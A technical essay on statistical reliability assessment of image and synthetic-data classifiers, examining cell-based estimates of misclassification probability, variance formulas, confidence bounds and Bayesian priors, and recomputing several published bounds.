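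Whether a cell's failure probability is $10^{-19}$ or $10^{-12}$ hardly matters for the pmi, but it would matter if the probability could be $10^{-3}$, and a standard deviation of 13% does not rule that out. The estimate also depends on assuming that inputs are uniform within the cell, which for an image means independent random noise in every pixel. Suppose instead that one input in a million in this cell has a smudge, and the classifier mislabels half of the smudged images. The failure probability is then $5\times10^{-7}$, nearly a trillion times the estimate.

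### What the image experiments left out

In their 2021 image experiments, Zhao and colleagues used the same estimator on the 170,000 MNIST cells and 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells with the highest weights. They left out the variance of the cell estimates, saying that Webb and colleagues had omitted it. They therefore reported a pmi of 0.0365 for MNIST and 0.2344 for CIFAR-10, without a variance or the upper bound that the method was meant to produce.

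Webb and colleagues showed one way to measure the scatter when they repeated their estimates 30 times and drew error bars of three standard errors. With so many cells, this is slow. At the reported 0.43 seconds per MNIST cell and 6.74 seconds per CIFAR-10 cell, one pass takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10, so 30 passes would take about 25 and 54 days. The assessor could avoid most of this time by repeating only the estimates for the cells that contribute most to the sum.

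Dong and colleagues restored the upper bound for images by sampling regions at random, but treated errors within the regions as negligible. They defend this for cases where the estimators are fairly reliable and the sample is much smaller than the list of regions it is drawn from. On MNIST, however, the sample and the list both contained 70,000 regions. Random errors within regions are still only a minor problem, because they increase the spread between the estimates, and Dong and colleagues calculate the variance from that spread. An error that pushes all the estimates in the same direction does not increase the spread, so the variance does not reflect it.

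Such errors can be much larger than the random ones. The normally trained MNIST classifiers in the two papers have the same test error, 0.0235, but the estimated pmi was 0.0365 in the first paper and 0.000474 in the second, 77 times smaller. The choice of regions and the weighting had changed, and intervals on the individual cells would not have covered the difference.

### Intervals for splitting estimates

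Statistical model checking estimates probabilities by simulating a formal model of a system, and typically gives a confidence interval with each point estimate, according to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025). For classifiers, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for a new version of splitting that uses examples to learn which inputs are close to failure. The paper compares this version with standard splitting on 100 MNIST images, using a million random perturbations of each image as the reference.

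The reference gave an average failure probability of 0.0040. The new version came within 1% of it, while standard splitting gave 0.0096. Wang and colleagues attribute this overestimate to badly chosen thresholds. Overestimating is the safer error here, but the error is far larger than the formula for ideal sampling predicts. Standard splitting also used about 447,000 classifier runs per image. At a failure probability of 0.004, the same number of plain samples would give a relative standard error of about 2%, so splitting is worth the added complexity only for much rarer failures.

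The guarantee itself is of no use for an upper bound. Under a condition on the estimates at each level, the final estimate $\hat P$ and the true probability $P$ along the path of levels satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat P \le \frac{P}{\delta}$$

At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true failure probability. This limits the estimate from above and therefore the true probability from below, although Wang and colleagues call it an upper bound. An estimate of zero would satisfy it even if the classifier failed on every input.

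*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) comes closer to what the cell method needs. It uses splitting to test whether a network's failure probability around an input is below a critical level, with theoretical guarantees that do not require a very large sample. If the test limits the chance of passing a cell whose failure probability is above the critical level, an assessor can use that level as the upper limit for a cell that passes. A critical level of $10^{-6}$ would be easier to defend than $10^{-19}$, and low enough for most purposes.

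### Proofs that cover part of a cell

Formal verification can prove that a classifier gives the same label to every input in a region. If that label is correct and the region covers the whole cell, the cell's failure probability is zero and needs no interval. For an empty cell, the proof does not establish whether the label is correct.

Often the proof covers only part of the cell. If it covers a share $v_i$ of the volume, all failures must lie in the rest. With uniform inputs, this gives

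$$\lambda_i \le 1-v_i$$

If inputs are uniformly distributed within a cell, a proof that covers 99% of the cell's volume limits its failure probability to 0.01. Otherwise, the limit is the probability that an input from the cell falls in the unproved part, which can be higher than that part's share of the volume.

Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues state this differently, writing that the assessor can conservatively set the estimated failure probability to the proportion of the cell that the robust region covers. Taken literally, this gives a fully proved cell a failure probability of 1 and a cell with no proof a failure probability of 0. They appear to have meant the probability of a correct answer. When Dong and colleagues ran a formal verification tool on one cell for each of their four image classifiers, it could not verify any of the cells. Without a proof for some smaller region,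 an assessor who followed the sentence literally would record all four cells as free of failures, although splitting estimated a failure probability of 0.4177 for one of them.

Partial proofs help much less with images than with the two-dimensional examples. Suppose the proved region has the same shape as the cell but 99% of its width. In two dimensions, it covers 98% of the cell. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the region covers $0.99^{784}$, or about 0.04%, of the cell, and the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.9996.

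When the proof covers a large share of the cell, the assessor can combine it with sampling by testing only the unproved part. If 99% of the cell is proved and 100 tests in the remainder produce no failures, the 95% limit is $0.01\times0.03=0.0003$, compared with 0.03 if the same tests were spread over the whole cell. Dividing the cell further can also tighten the limit. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (2021) does this for functions whose output can change only at a limited rate, and gives lower and upper bounds on the failure probability.

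Some verification results are statistical. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) estimates volumes from 2,000 samples, mostly with 90% intervals less than one percent wide. If the unproved share is about 1%, the interval can be as wide as the share being estimated, so the upper end should go into the sum. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether a network's output stays the same with at least a given probability under Gaussian noise, and reaches more than 99.99% confidence on nearly all problems. Its experiments mostly use a required probability of 0.95, so a cell that passes could still fail on up to 5% of inputs.

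## Turn the parts into one upper bound

The assessor can estimate the pmi by multiplying each cell's weight by its failure probability and adding up the products. To get an upper bound, the assessor also needs the variance of that sum. Dong and colleagues calculate it by assuming that all the cell weights and cell failure probabilities are independent, which makes the variance very small.

### The variance of a sum of products

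The variance of any sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair of terms:

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda]=\sum_{i}\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i\lambda_i]+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{Op}_i\lambda_i,\ \mathrm{Op}_j\lambda_j)$$

For a single cell, independence between the weight and the failure probability means that the mean of the product is the product of the means, and the same holds for the squares. The variance of the product is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i^2]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2$. Replacing each mean square by the variance plus the squared mean gives

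$$\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i\lambda_i]=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i]+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]+\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]$$

Dong and colleagues add this up over all cells and drop the covariances. The running example has 62,500 cells and so about 1.95 billion pairs, which means that even very small covariances could outweigh the terms that remain. If the weights are independent of the failure probabilities, the covariance for a pair of cells is

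$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_j]\,\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_i,\lambda_j)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]\mathbb{E}[\lambda_j]\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{Op}_i,\mathrm{Op}_j)+\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_i,\lambda_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{Op}_i,\mathrm{Op}_j)$$

The simulation errors in different cells are independent, because the computer draws the test points for each cell separately. The weights, however, depend on one another because they all come from the same data points. In the running example, a single data point noticeably raises the weights of thousands of cells around it.

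Adding up the variances of the cell weights gives a total that depends on the size of the cells. Suppose the assessor halves the side of every cell. There are now four times as many cells, each with a quarter of the area. The variance of a weight is proportional to the square of the area, so each variance falls to a sixteenth and their sum falls to a quarter. But the assessor has collected no new data, so the operational profile is as uncertain as before.

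### The normal bound

Dong and colleagues then treat $\lambda$ as normally distributed and calculate the bound as

$$\mathrm{Ub}_{1-\alpha}=\mathbb{E}[\lambda]+z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and 1.96 for 97.5%.

In the example with four cells and 1,000 tests in each, take the weights as known. Only the middle term of the variance is then left, and cell A drops out because it had no failures:

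$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda]\approx 0.3^2\times 1.0\times10^{-6}+0.15^2\times 2.0\times10^{-6}+0.05^2\times 19.6\times10^{-6}\approx 1.84\times10^{-7}$$

The standard deviation is about 0.00043. The estimated pmi was 0.0016, so the one-sided 95% bound is $0.0016+1.645\times0.00043\approx0.0023$.

This bound leaves out cell A, which accounts for half of the demands. One way to include it is to split the 5% chance of error, giving 2.5% to cell A and 2.5% to the other three cells together. The exact 97.5% upper bound for cell A is 0.0037, which contributes 0.0018 after weighting. The normal 97.5% bound for the other cells is 0.0024. The sum is about 0.0043, nearly twice the original normal bound.

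The accuracy of the normal curve depends more on the number of failures than on the number of cells, although Dong and colleagues justify it by arguing that a sum of many terms is approximately normal. If 1,000 cells of equal weight each have a failure probability of 0.0003, and the assessor runs ten tests in each, the expected number of failures in the 10,000 tests is three. With no failures the bound is zero, and with one failure it is about 0.00026, both below the true pmi of 0.0003. The chance of getting at most one failure is 20%, so the nominal 95% bound covers the true value only 80% of the time.

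Dividing the square of the estimate by its variance gives a quick check on the normal approximation. For a plain count of rare failures, the result is roughly the number of failures. For the four cells it is about 14, although the tests produced 23 failures, because failures in different cells carry different weights. For a count of 14, the exact 95% limit is 21.9 and the normal limit is 20.2, so the normal bound is about 8% too low, before any allowance for cell A. The shortfall would be between 1% and 2% with a hundred failures and about a quarter with three.

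### Recomputing the published bounds

Zhao and colleagues published 97.5% bounds for the three synthetic datasets, and Dong and colleagues reprinted them. These bounds do not fit the formula if the values in the variance column are variances.

| Dataset | Estimated pmi | Printed variance | Printed 97.5% bound | Bound if the column holds standard deviations | Bound if it holds variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
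| Running example | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| DS-1 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.008317 | 0.0156 |
| DS-2 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.005253 | 0.0080 |

The printed bounds match the fifth column, apart from differences in the last digit that rounding can explain. Either the column holds standard deviations under the wrong heading, or it holds variances and the bounds were calculated without taking the square root. In the second case, the correct bounds would be 50% to 90% higher.

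The wrong heading is much more likely, because the formula cannot produce a variance as large as 0.000004 in the running example. With at least two tests per cell, the estimated variance of a cell failure probability is never larger than the estimated probability itself. This limits the contribution of the cell tests to

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\le \max_i(\mathrm{Op}_i)\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\lambda_i$$

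or the largest weight times the estimated pmi. A density made of Gaussian bumps with a bandwidth of 0.2 cannot exceed 3.98 anywhere on the square, so no cell can weigh more than about 0.000064. Multiplying this by 0.004891 gives a variance of at most 0.0000003, less than a tenth of the printed figure. Uncertainty in the weights adds much less than that, since each weight is an average over all the data points.

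So the printed bounds are probably what the formula gives, and the formula is why they are so narrow. In the running example, the bound is only 0.16% above the estimate. With a pmi of about 0.0049, an assessor using ordinary statistical testing would need around 300 million independent demands with known correct answers to get a standard deviation of 0.000004. A computer can reach that number by testing 62,500 cells about 5,000 times each. The calculation treats these simulated points much like 300 million real demands, although their labels and weights all come from one dataset.

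None of this would change whether these classifiers are accepted under the original challenge's target. Siemens suggested that a misclassification probability of $10^{-3}$ or lower could be sufficient for safety-related applications, and that safety-critical ones would need a much lower probability. All three estimates are at least four times the $10^{-3}$ limit, even before adding a margin.

### Test errors above the bounds

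The test error is higher than the printed bound on all three datasets. It is 0.0180 in the running example (3.7 times the bound), 0.0800 for DS-1 (9.6 times) and 0.0079 for DS-2 (1.5 times). If the column held variances, the test error would still be about twice the recomputed bound in the running example and five times the bound for DS-1. For DS-2, it would be just below the recomputed bound of 0.0080.

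How much this counts against the bounds depends on the number of points in the test sets. Neither Zhao and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, nor the page for the released code, *The Reliability Assessment Model (RAM) for Deep Learning Classifiers*, gives that number for the synthetic data. The code page does identify the classifiers as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

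The printed error rates still suggest that chance could explain either gap only if the test set were very small. For DS-1, the smallest test set that could give an error of 0.0800 has 25 points and two errors. Even with so few points, the chance of two or more errors would be only about 2% if the pmi equalled the printed bound. In the running example, the chance falls from about 5% for three or more errors in 167 points to about 0.1% for nine or more in 500.

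DS-2 is a closer case. Its test error would contradict the bound at the 5% level only if the test set had roughly 2,500 points or more.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets each contain 10,000 images. The normally trained MNIST classifier has an estimated pmi of 0.000474, which implies about five errors, but it mislabelled 235 images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier has an estimated pmi of 0.0968, which implies 968 errors, but it made 1,628. Both differences are too large to be due to chance. They could come from wrong labels in empty cells, a faulty weighting, or errors that many cells share, and the bound does not allow for any of these.

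A test set that represents the operational profile gives an upper bound without cells, a density estimate or a majority vote. If the running example had 1,000 test points and 18 errors, the exact 97.5% upper limit would be about 0.028, nearly six times the printed bound. This limit is looser because it uses only points whose correct labels are known.

Newly labelled points from the operational profile would give an assessor a direct check. If the pmi were no higher than 0.004899, ten or more errors in 1,000 new points would occur less than 3% of the time. Siemens planned a similar check, a second phase in which teams would label further datasets so that the jury could take the results into account.

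### Uneven weights in the sampled version

For images, where Dong and colleagues test a random sample of $k$ regions, they use a different variance formula, which they take from a textbook on data analysis in physics:

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda]=\frac{S^2}{k-1},\qquad S^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\,(\hat\lambda_i-\hat\lambda)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight of region $i$ as a share of the total weight, so $S^2$ is the weighted spread of the regional estimates around their weighted average. Dividing by $k-1$ is correct if all regions have the same weight. If a few regions have most of the weight, the average depends mainly on them, and the others add little precision.

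The effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted observations that would carry the same information as the data in hand. If the weights have no connection with the failure probabilities, it is

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^2}$$

Suppose there are 100 regions, one with a weight of 50 and 99 with a weight of 0.5 each. The weights sum to 99.5 and their squares to 2,524.75, so the effective sample size is $k_{\mathrm{eff}}=99.5^2/2524.75\approx3.9$. The formula divides by 99 instead of about four, which makes the standard deviation about five times too small. The spread $S^2$ also tends to be too small, because the heavy region pulls the average towards its own value. Together, these errors make the standard deviation nearly six times too small. Dividing by $k_{\mathrm{eff}}-1$ instead of $k-1$ corrects both.

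Suppose the heavy region has no failures and the other 99 each have a failure probability of 0.1. The estimated pmi is 0.050. The published formula gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.060, and the corrected one gives 0.107. Even the corrected bound is doubtful, because a normal approximation is unreliable with an effective sample size of four.

Dong and colleagues saw signs of this problem on MNIST. The variance rose and fell as they added regions, and the upper bound was relatively loose. They attributed both to very uneven weights. When a few heavy regions dominate an estimate, it jumps each time the sample picks up another one.

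Dong and colleagues do not report effective sample sizes, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Training pushes a variational autoencoder to spread its compressed images roughly like a standard normal distribution. If the compressed images followed that distribution exactly, and the weights were the exact densities, the effective sample size would be $(\sqrt3/2)^d$ times $k$ in $d$ dimensions. This is 32% of the regions with the 8 dimensions used for MNIST, and 10% with the 16 used for CIFAR-10. The standard deviation would be too small by a factor of 1.8 for MNIST and 3.2 for CIFAR-10. The second factor may be too high, because Dong and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 weights flatter than those for MNIST.

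With samples this large, the correction hardly changes the bounds. For the normally trained MNIST classifier, the published formula gives a 97.5% bound of at most 0.00064, based on 70,000 regions and an estimate of 0.000474. An effective sample of 22,000 would raise the bound to about 0.00076, still far below the test error of 0.0235. The correction matters more when an assessor can evaluate only a few hundred regions.

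With equal weights, which are correct for regions around representative data points, the effective sample size is $k$ and the published formula needs no correction.

### An exact bound when no test fails

The normal bound does not work when the tests produce no failures, but the assessor can then calculate an exact bound. This bound holds for any combination of cell failure probabilities. It requires fixed weights $w_i$ that sum to one and $n_i$ independent tests in each cell $i$.

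If the cells have failure probabilities $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$, the chance that every test succeeds is $\prod_i(1-\lambda_i)^{n_i}$. The assessor looks for the combination with the highest pmi among all those that would give this result with a probability of at least $\alpha$:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i\lambda_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \prod_i(1-\lambda_i)^{n_i}\ge\alpha$$

The maximum is a valid upper confidence bound. If the true pmi is above it, the true failure probabilities must violate the constraint, so the chance of a run without failures was below $\alpha$. The bound holds whether the cells all share one weakness or have nothing in common, because the search covers every combination of failure probabilities.

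A computer can solve this easily, and there is also a simple formula. Since $\lambda_i$ is never larger than $-\ln(1-\lambda_i)$,

$$\sum_i w_i\lambda_i\le\sum_i\frac{w_i}{n_i}\bigl(-n_i\ln(1-\lambda_i)\bigr)\le\max_i\left(\frac{w_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac1\alpha$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 2.996, so the bound is about three times the largest ratio of weight to tests. The formula is never below the true maximum, and it is very close to it when failure probabilities are small. In the worst case, all the failures are in the cell with the largest ratio, which has the fewest tests relative to its demands.

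If none of the 4,000 tests in the four-cell example had failed, the bound would be about 0.0015, because cell A has the largest ratio of weight to tests, $0.5/1000$. Dividing the same tests in proportion to the weights, with 2,000 in cell A, 1,200 in B, 600 in C and 200 in D, would make every ratio $1/4000$ and lower the bound to 0.00075.

That is the ordinary binomial bound for 4,000 successful demands, and the match is exact. With $N$ tests in total and $n_i=Nw_i$, the inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means gives

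$$1-\sum_i w_i\lambda_i=\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)\ \ge\ \prod_i(1-\lambda_i)^{w_i}=\Bigl(\prod_i(1-\lambda_i)^{n_i}\Bigr)^{1/N}\ \ge\ \alpha^{1/N}$$

The pmi is therefore at most $1-\alpha^{1/N}$. It reaches this value when every cell has the same failure probability, so no smaller upper bound would be valid for all combinations. Dividing the input space into cells gives the same bound here as simple random testing.

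Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, start from the principle that the number of tests for each class of demand should be proportional to its frequency, and derive bounds for systems whose actual use differs from the test profile. The formula above gives one simple bound of this kind. If a share $t_i$ of the $N$ tests falls in class $i$, the bound is about $3/N$ times the largest value of $w_i/t_i$. In the earlier example, ships made up 10% of the images but 1% of the demands. The other classes together have the largest ratio, 1.1, so the mismatch raises the bound by 10%. If ships had instead made up 1% of the images and 10% of the demands, the bound would be ten times as large.

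*On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing* (Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, 1993) had already compared random testing with partition testing using upper confidence bounds that took account of the cost of errors. The maximisation can include costs by multiplying each weight by a cost. For the traffic lights, an assessor who cares only about red lights misclassified as green can set the cost to zero in every cell whose correct label is green. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) addresses a related problem, bounding the pfd of a whole software system using failure-free tests of its components.

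Proportional allocation still gives a simple bound if some tests fail. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that, at the usual confidence levels, the ordinary binomial limit for the total number of failures stays valid even when the failure probabilities differ between tests. Six failures in 4,000 proportionally allocated tests would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.0030 failures per demand.

To get the smallest variance, survey statisticians replace proportional allocation with a rule that makes the number of tests in each cell proportional to $w_i\sqrt{\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)}$, so that more tests go where the results vary most. Dong and colleagues mention two similar methods for classifiers, one based on stratified sampling and one based on signs that the classifier will mislabel an input. In the four-cell example, the statisticians' rule would reduce the standard deviation from 0.00043 to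 0.00037. But if the assessor used the estimates from the first 4,000 tests to plan the next 4,000, cell A would get no tests, because its estimated failure probability is zero. An assessor should therefore set a minimum number of tests for every cell with a substantial weight.

A cell without any tests could have a failure probability of 1, so the exact bound includes its whole weight. If untested cells receive 5% of demands, the bound is at least 0.05.

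This makes the bound useless for images if the assessor picks the regions by hand, since almost all cells remain untested. Random selection avoids the problem. Suppose the assessor draws $k$ regions independently with probabilities that match actual use, runs $n$ tests in each, and sees no failures. A region with failure probability $\lambda_i$ passes with probability $(1-\lambda_i)^n$, which is at most $1-\lambda_i$. The chance that all $k$ regions pass is therefore at most $(1-\lambda)^k$, where $\lambda$ is the pmi. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the bound $1-\alpha^{1/k}$, which is about $3/k$, or 0.00012 for 25,000 regions.

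This bound does not depend on the number of tests per region. In the worst case, the classifier fails on every input in a few regions and on none elsewhere, so one test in a region is enough to show which kind it is. More tests around the same image would not lower the bound unless the assessor could rule out this worst case on other grounds.

When the input space has few enough dimensions for the assessor to test every cell, the exact bound can become extremely small. In the running example, 1,000 tests per cell without a failure would give a 95% bound below 0.0000002. That bound would still depend on correct labels. In the earlier example of a misplaced boundary, no test would fail if the boundary were off by exactly two cell widths, although the true pmi would be 0.008.

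## Choose Bayesian priors for cells and weights

The normal bound leaves out any cell that passes all its tests, but a Bayesian prior keeps some uncertainty about it. Zhao and colleagues also expect that Bayesian estimators with joint priors over many cells could relax the assumption that cells are independent. The simplest Bayesian choice, a separate vague prior for each cell, keeps that assumption and can produce a pmi hundreds of times higher than the test results support.

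### Beta priors for cells and a Dirichlet prior for weights

The usual prior for a failure probability is a beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), with mean $a/(a+b)$. Updating it takes only addition. After $f_i$ failures in $n_i$ tests of cell $c_i$, the posterior is Beta($a+f_i$, $b+n_i-f_i$), with mean $e_i$ and variance $v_i$:

$$e_i=\frac{a+f_i}{a+b+n_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{e_i(1-e_i)}{a+b+n_i+1}$$

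The prior therefore affects the posterior mean by adding $a$ imaginary failures and $b$ imaginary successes to the observed counts. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one of each.

The weights need a joint prior because they must sum to one. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to several shares of a whole, with one parameter $\gamma_i$ for each cell. If $N_i$ recorded demands fall in cell $c_i$, the assessor adds $N_i$ to $\gamma_i$. The posterior mean weight is then $w_i=(\gamma_i+N_i)/S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the updated parameters. The recorded demands do not need correct labels, so they are easier to collect than test cases.

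Suppose the cell failure probabilities are independent of one another and of the weights. The posterior mean and variance of the pmi are then

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda]=\sum_i w_i e_i$$

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda]=\sum_i\left(w_i^2+\frac{w_i(1-w_i)}{S+1}\right)v_i+\frac{1}{S+1}\left(\sum_i w_i e_i^2-\Bigl(\sum_i w_i e_i\Bigr)^2\right)$$

The first sum in the variance comes mainly from uncertainty about the cell failure probabilities. The last term comes from uncertainty about the weights and grows when some cells are much worse than others. Unlike the published variance formula, this one accounts for how raising one weight must lower the others.

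In the example with four cells and 1,000 tests in each, we can give every cell a uniform prior. If the weights come from 1,000 recorded demands (500, 300, 150 and 50) and a Dirichlet prior with all parameters equal to 1, the posterior mean of the pmi is 0.0026, with a standard deviation of 0.00075. The earlier estimate was 0.0016. A gamma distribution with this posterior mean and variance gives a 95% credible bound of about 0.0040. The earlier bounds were 0.0023 without cell A and 0.0043 with it. Uncertainty about the weights accounts for 3% of the variance here. With 100 recorded demands in the same proportions, it would account for about a quarter.

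Miller and colleagues derived Bayesian formulas for software that has passed every test. They model the input space as a discrete set of inputs, which need not be equally likely, and consider the formulas particularly suitable for reusable and life-critical software. The beta–Dirichlet model also suits reuse, because the same four cell posteriors can be combined with another operator's cell weights. For the earlier operator with 5% of demands in cell A and half in cell D, the mean pmi is 0.0117.

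Pietrantuono and colleagues demonstrated their two-stage inference on contrived examples and real web services. In the beta–Dirichlet model, an assessor can also work in two stages, updating the failure probabilities from the tests and the weights from the usage records. When the profile changes, the assessor needs new data only for the weights.

### Vague priors on 1,000 cells

Four cells are too few to reveal the problem with independent priors. Take 1,000 cells of equal weight and give each a uniform prior. Each failure probability has a prior mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. The pmi is the average of the 1,000, so its prior mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is only

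$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{12\times1000}}\approx0.009$$

An assessor who meant to express ignorance is now almost certain, before any test, that the classifier fails on 47% to 53% of demands. The errors in the individual guesses average out because the model treats them as independent.

If ten tests in each cell produce no failures, the posterior for each cell is Beta(1, 11), with mean 1/12. The pmi therefore has a posterior mean of about 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.0024. This mean is nearly 280 times the exact 95% confidence bound, which is about 0.0003 for the same 10,000 tests divided in proportion to the weights. That bound holds whatever the individual failure probabilities are.

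Across 1,000 cells, uniform priors add 1,000 imaginary failures and 1,000 imaginary successes to the 10,000 real successes, which gives 1,000 failures in 12,000 tests, or 0.083. A finer partition adds more imaginary failures without adding any evidence about the classifier.

| Equal cells | Tests per cell, none failed | Posterior mean of the pmi | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
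| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0115 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.337 |

The last two bounds are only slightly above their means. The margins are narrow for the same reason as in the published bounds, but these means come almost entirely from the prior.

If every cell passes all its tests, the result should make the assessor doubt independent uniform priors on the cells. With a uniform prior, a cell passes ten tests with probability 1/11, so 1,000 independent cells all pass with probability $(1/11)^{1000}$, or about $10^{-1041}$. A single uniform prior on the pmi would give the same 10,000 successes a probability of about one in 10,000. The assessor can catch the problem before testing by drawing a failure probability for every cell from its prior, calculating the pmi, and repeating this a few hundred times. If the resulting values all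 lie close to 0.5, the priors are not vague about the pmi.

When every cell is testable, more computing time reduces how much uniform priors inflate the estimate. Judging from the published standard deviation, each of the 62,500 cells in the running example had about 5,000 tests. With that many tests, uniform priors would raise the estimated pmi by about 0.0002, from 0.0049 to 0.0051. This increase is small compared with the estimate but about 25 times the published margin of 0.000008.

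### Other ways to express ignorance

Replacing the uniform prior with another vague prior changes the answer but doesn't solve the problem. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, point out that no single prior represents ignorance. Under a uniform prior, a failure probability is as likely to be between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 0.3. Someone else might think it as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1, which leads to a log-uniform prior, where the logarithm of the probability is uniformly distributed. Bertolino and Strigini consider this closer to how people usually reason about software.

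With 1,000 independent log-uniform priors between $10^{-6}$ and 1, the pmi has a prior mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.006. After ten successful tests per cell, the posterior mean is 0.0084. This is a tenth of the result with uniform priors but still 28 times the exact bound.

Bertolino and Strigini also put some prior probability on a failure probability of exactly zero. They consider this implausible for most whole programs, though perhaps not for simple software developed to very strict standards. It is more plausible for a small cell far from any boundary between classes. The result then depends heavily on how much probability is put on zero. If each of the 1,000 cells has a 50% chance of being free of failures and otherwise a uniform prior, the posterior mean after the same tests is 0.007. If the chance is 99%, the posterior mean is 0.00008.

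A prior that excludes some values is riskier still because, as Bertolino and Strigini note, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that the prior sets to zero. They looked at programs that either have no faults or fail at or above some minimum rate. If the prior probability of having no faults is held fixed, raising this minimum makes it easier to conclude after successful tests that the program has no faults. It can also lower the probability that the program meets its reliability target, because a faulty program is then more likely to have a high failure rate.

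### Very low prior means

An assessor who notices that vague priors give an absurdly high pmi might lower the mean of each prior until the total looks reasonable. If every cell gets a Beta(1, 9999) prior, each cell's failure probability is still fairly uncertain, with a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation about as large. Over 1,000 independent cells, however, the pmi has a prior standard deviation of only 0.000003, so the assessor is already almost certain that it is below 0.00011.

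Tests can hardly change this. Suppose the true pmi is 0.005 and the 10,000 tests produce 50 failures. The priors contribute 1,000 imaginary failures in ten million imaginary tests, so the posterior mean is

$$\frac{1000+50}{1000\times10{,}010}\approx0.000105$$

The 95% credible bound is about 0.00011, a forty-fifth of the true pmi.

Dividing a single imaginary failure among all the cells seems to avoid both errors, but it makes the prior mean of the pmi one divided by the number of cells. For 1,000 cells, each prior is Beta(0.001, 0.999), and ten successful tests per cell give a posterior mean of 0.00009, close to the pooled result. For 62,500 cells, the prior mean is 0.000016, and the assessor could publish a 95% bound of about 0.00004 without running a test.

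### Weights for thousands of cells

Dirichlet priors have a similar problem. Suppose an assessor has 1,000 recorded demands for the 62,500 cells of the running example and sets every Dirichlet parameter to 1. This prior is equivalent to 62,500 imaginary demands spread evenly over the square, so it supplies 98% of the total posterior mean weight. The estimated pmi would fall from 0.0049 to about 0.0030, close to the unweighted average.

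If the assessor sets each parameter to 1/62,500, the whole prior carries as much weight as one recorded demand. This choice does not depend on the partition, because merging two cells adds their parameters. But cells without a recorded demand would share a total weight of at most 0.001, even though, with a smooth profile and so few records, more than 90% of future demands would fall in them. A kernel density estimate does better because each data point also raises the weights of nearby cells.

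The Dirichlet prior works best for a modest number of large groups with many records in each, such as types of object, times of day or weather conditions. An assessor could use it to estimate the weights of these groups, then use a density estimate to divide each group's weight among its cells.

### Priors that cells share

*Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) compares ways of estimating failure probabilities for equipment that has never failed. Methods that use data from similar equipment often give more accurate posteriors than vague priors do. For a cell, the corresponding data come from the rest of the classifier.

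A hierarchical model makes this possible by giving all the cells the same prior with unknown parameters:

$$\lambda_i\mid\mu,\nu\sim\mathrm{Beta}\bigl(\mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average failure probability across cells, and $\nu$ controls how closely the cells cluster around it. Both have priors of their own. Parameters like these, which describe the prior and not a single cell, are called hyperparameters. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ were known, the posterior mean for a cell would be

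$$\frac{\mu\nu+f_i}{\nu+n_i}$$

The estimate for a cell with many tests depends mostly on that cell's own results, while the estimate for a cell with few tests stays close to $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is unknown, every test in every cell helps to estimate it. Statisticians call this borrowing strength.

If the same 1,000 cells have a uniform prior on $\mu$, with $\nu$ fixed at 10, the pmi still has a prior mean of 0.5, but its standard deviation rises from 0.009 to 0.29 because an error in $\mu$ affects all the cells and does not average out. Any two cells have a prior correlation of 0.85. After ten successful tests per cell, the posterior mean of the pmi is about 0.00007 and the 95% credible bound is about 0.00026, close to the exact bound of 0.0003. With this prior, a finer partition no longer adds an imaginary failure for every new cell.

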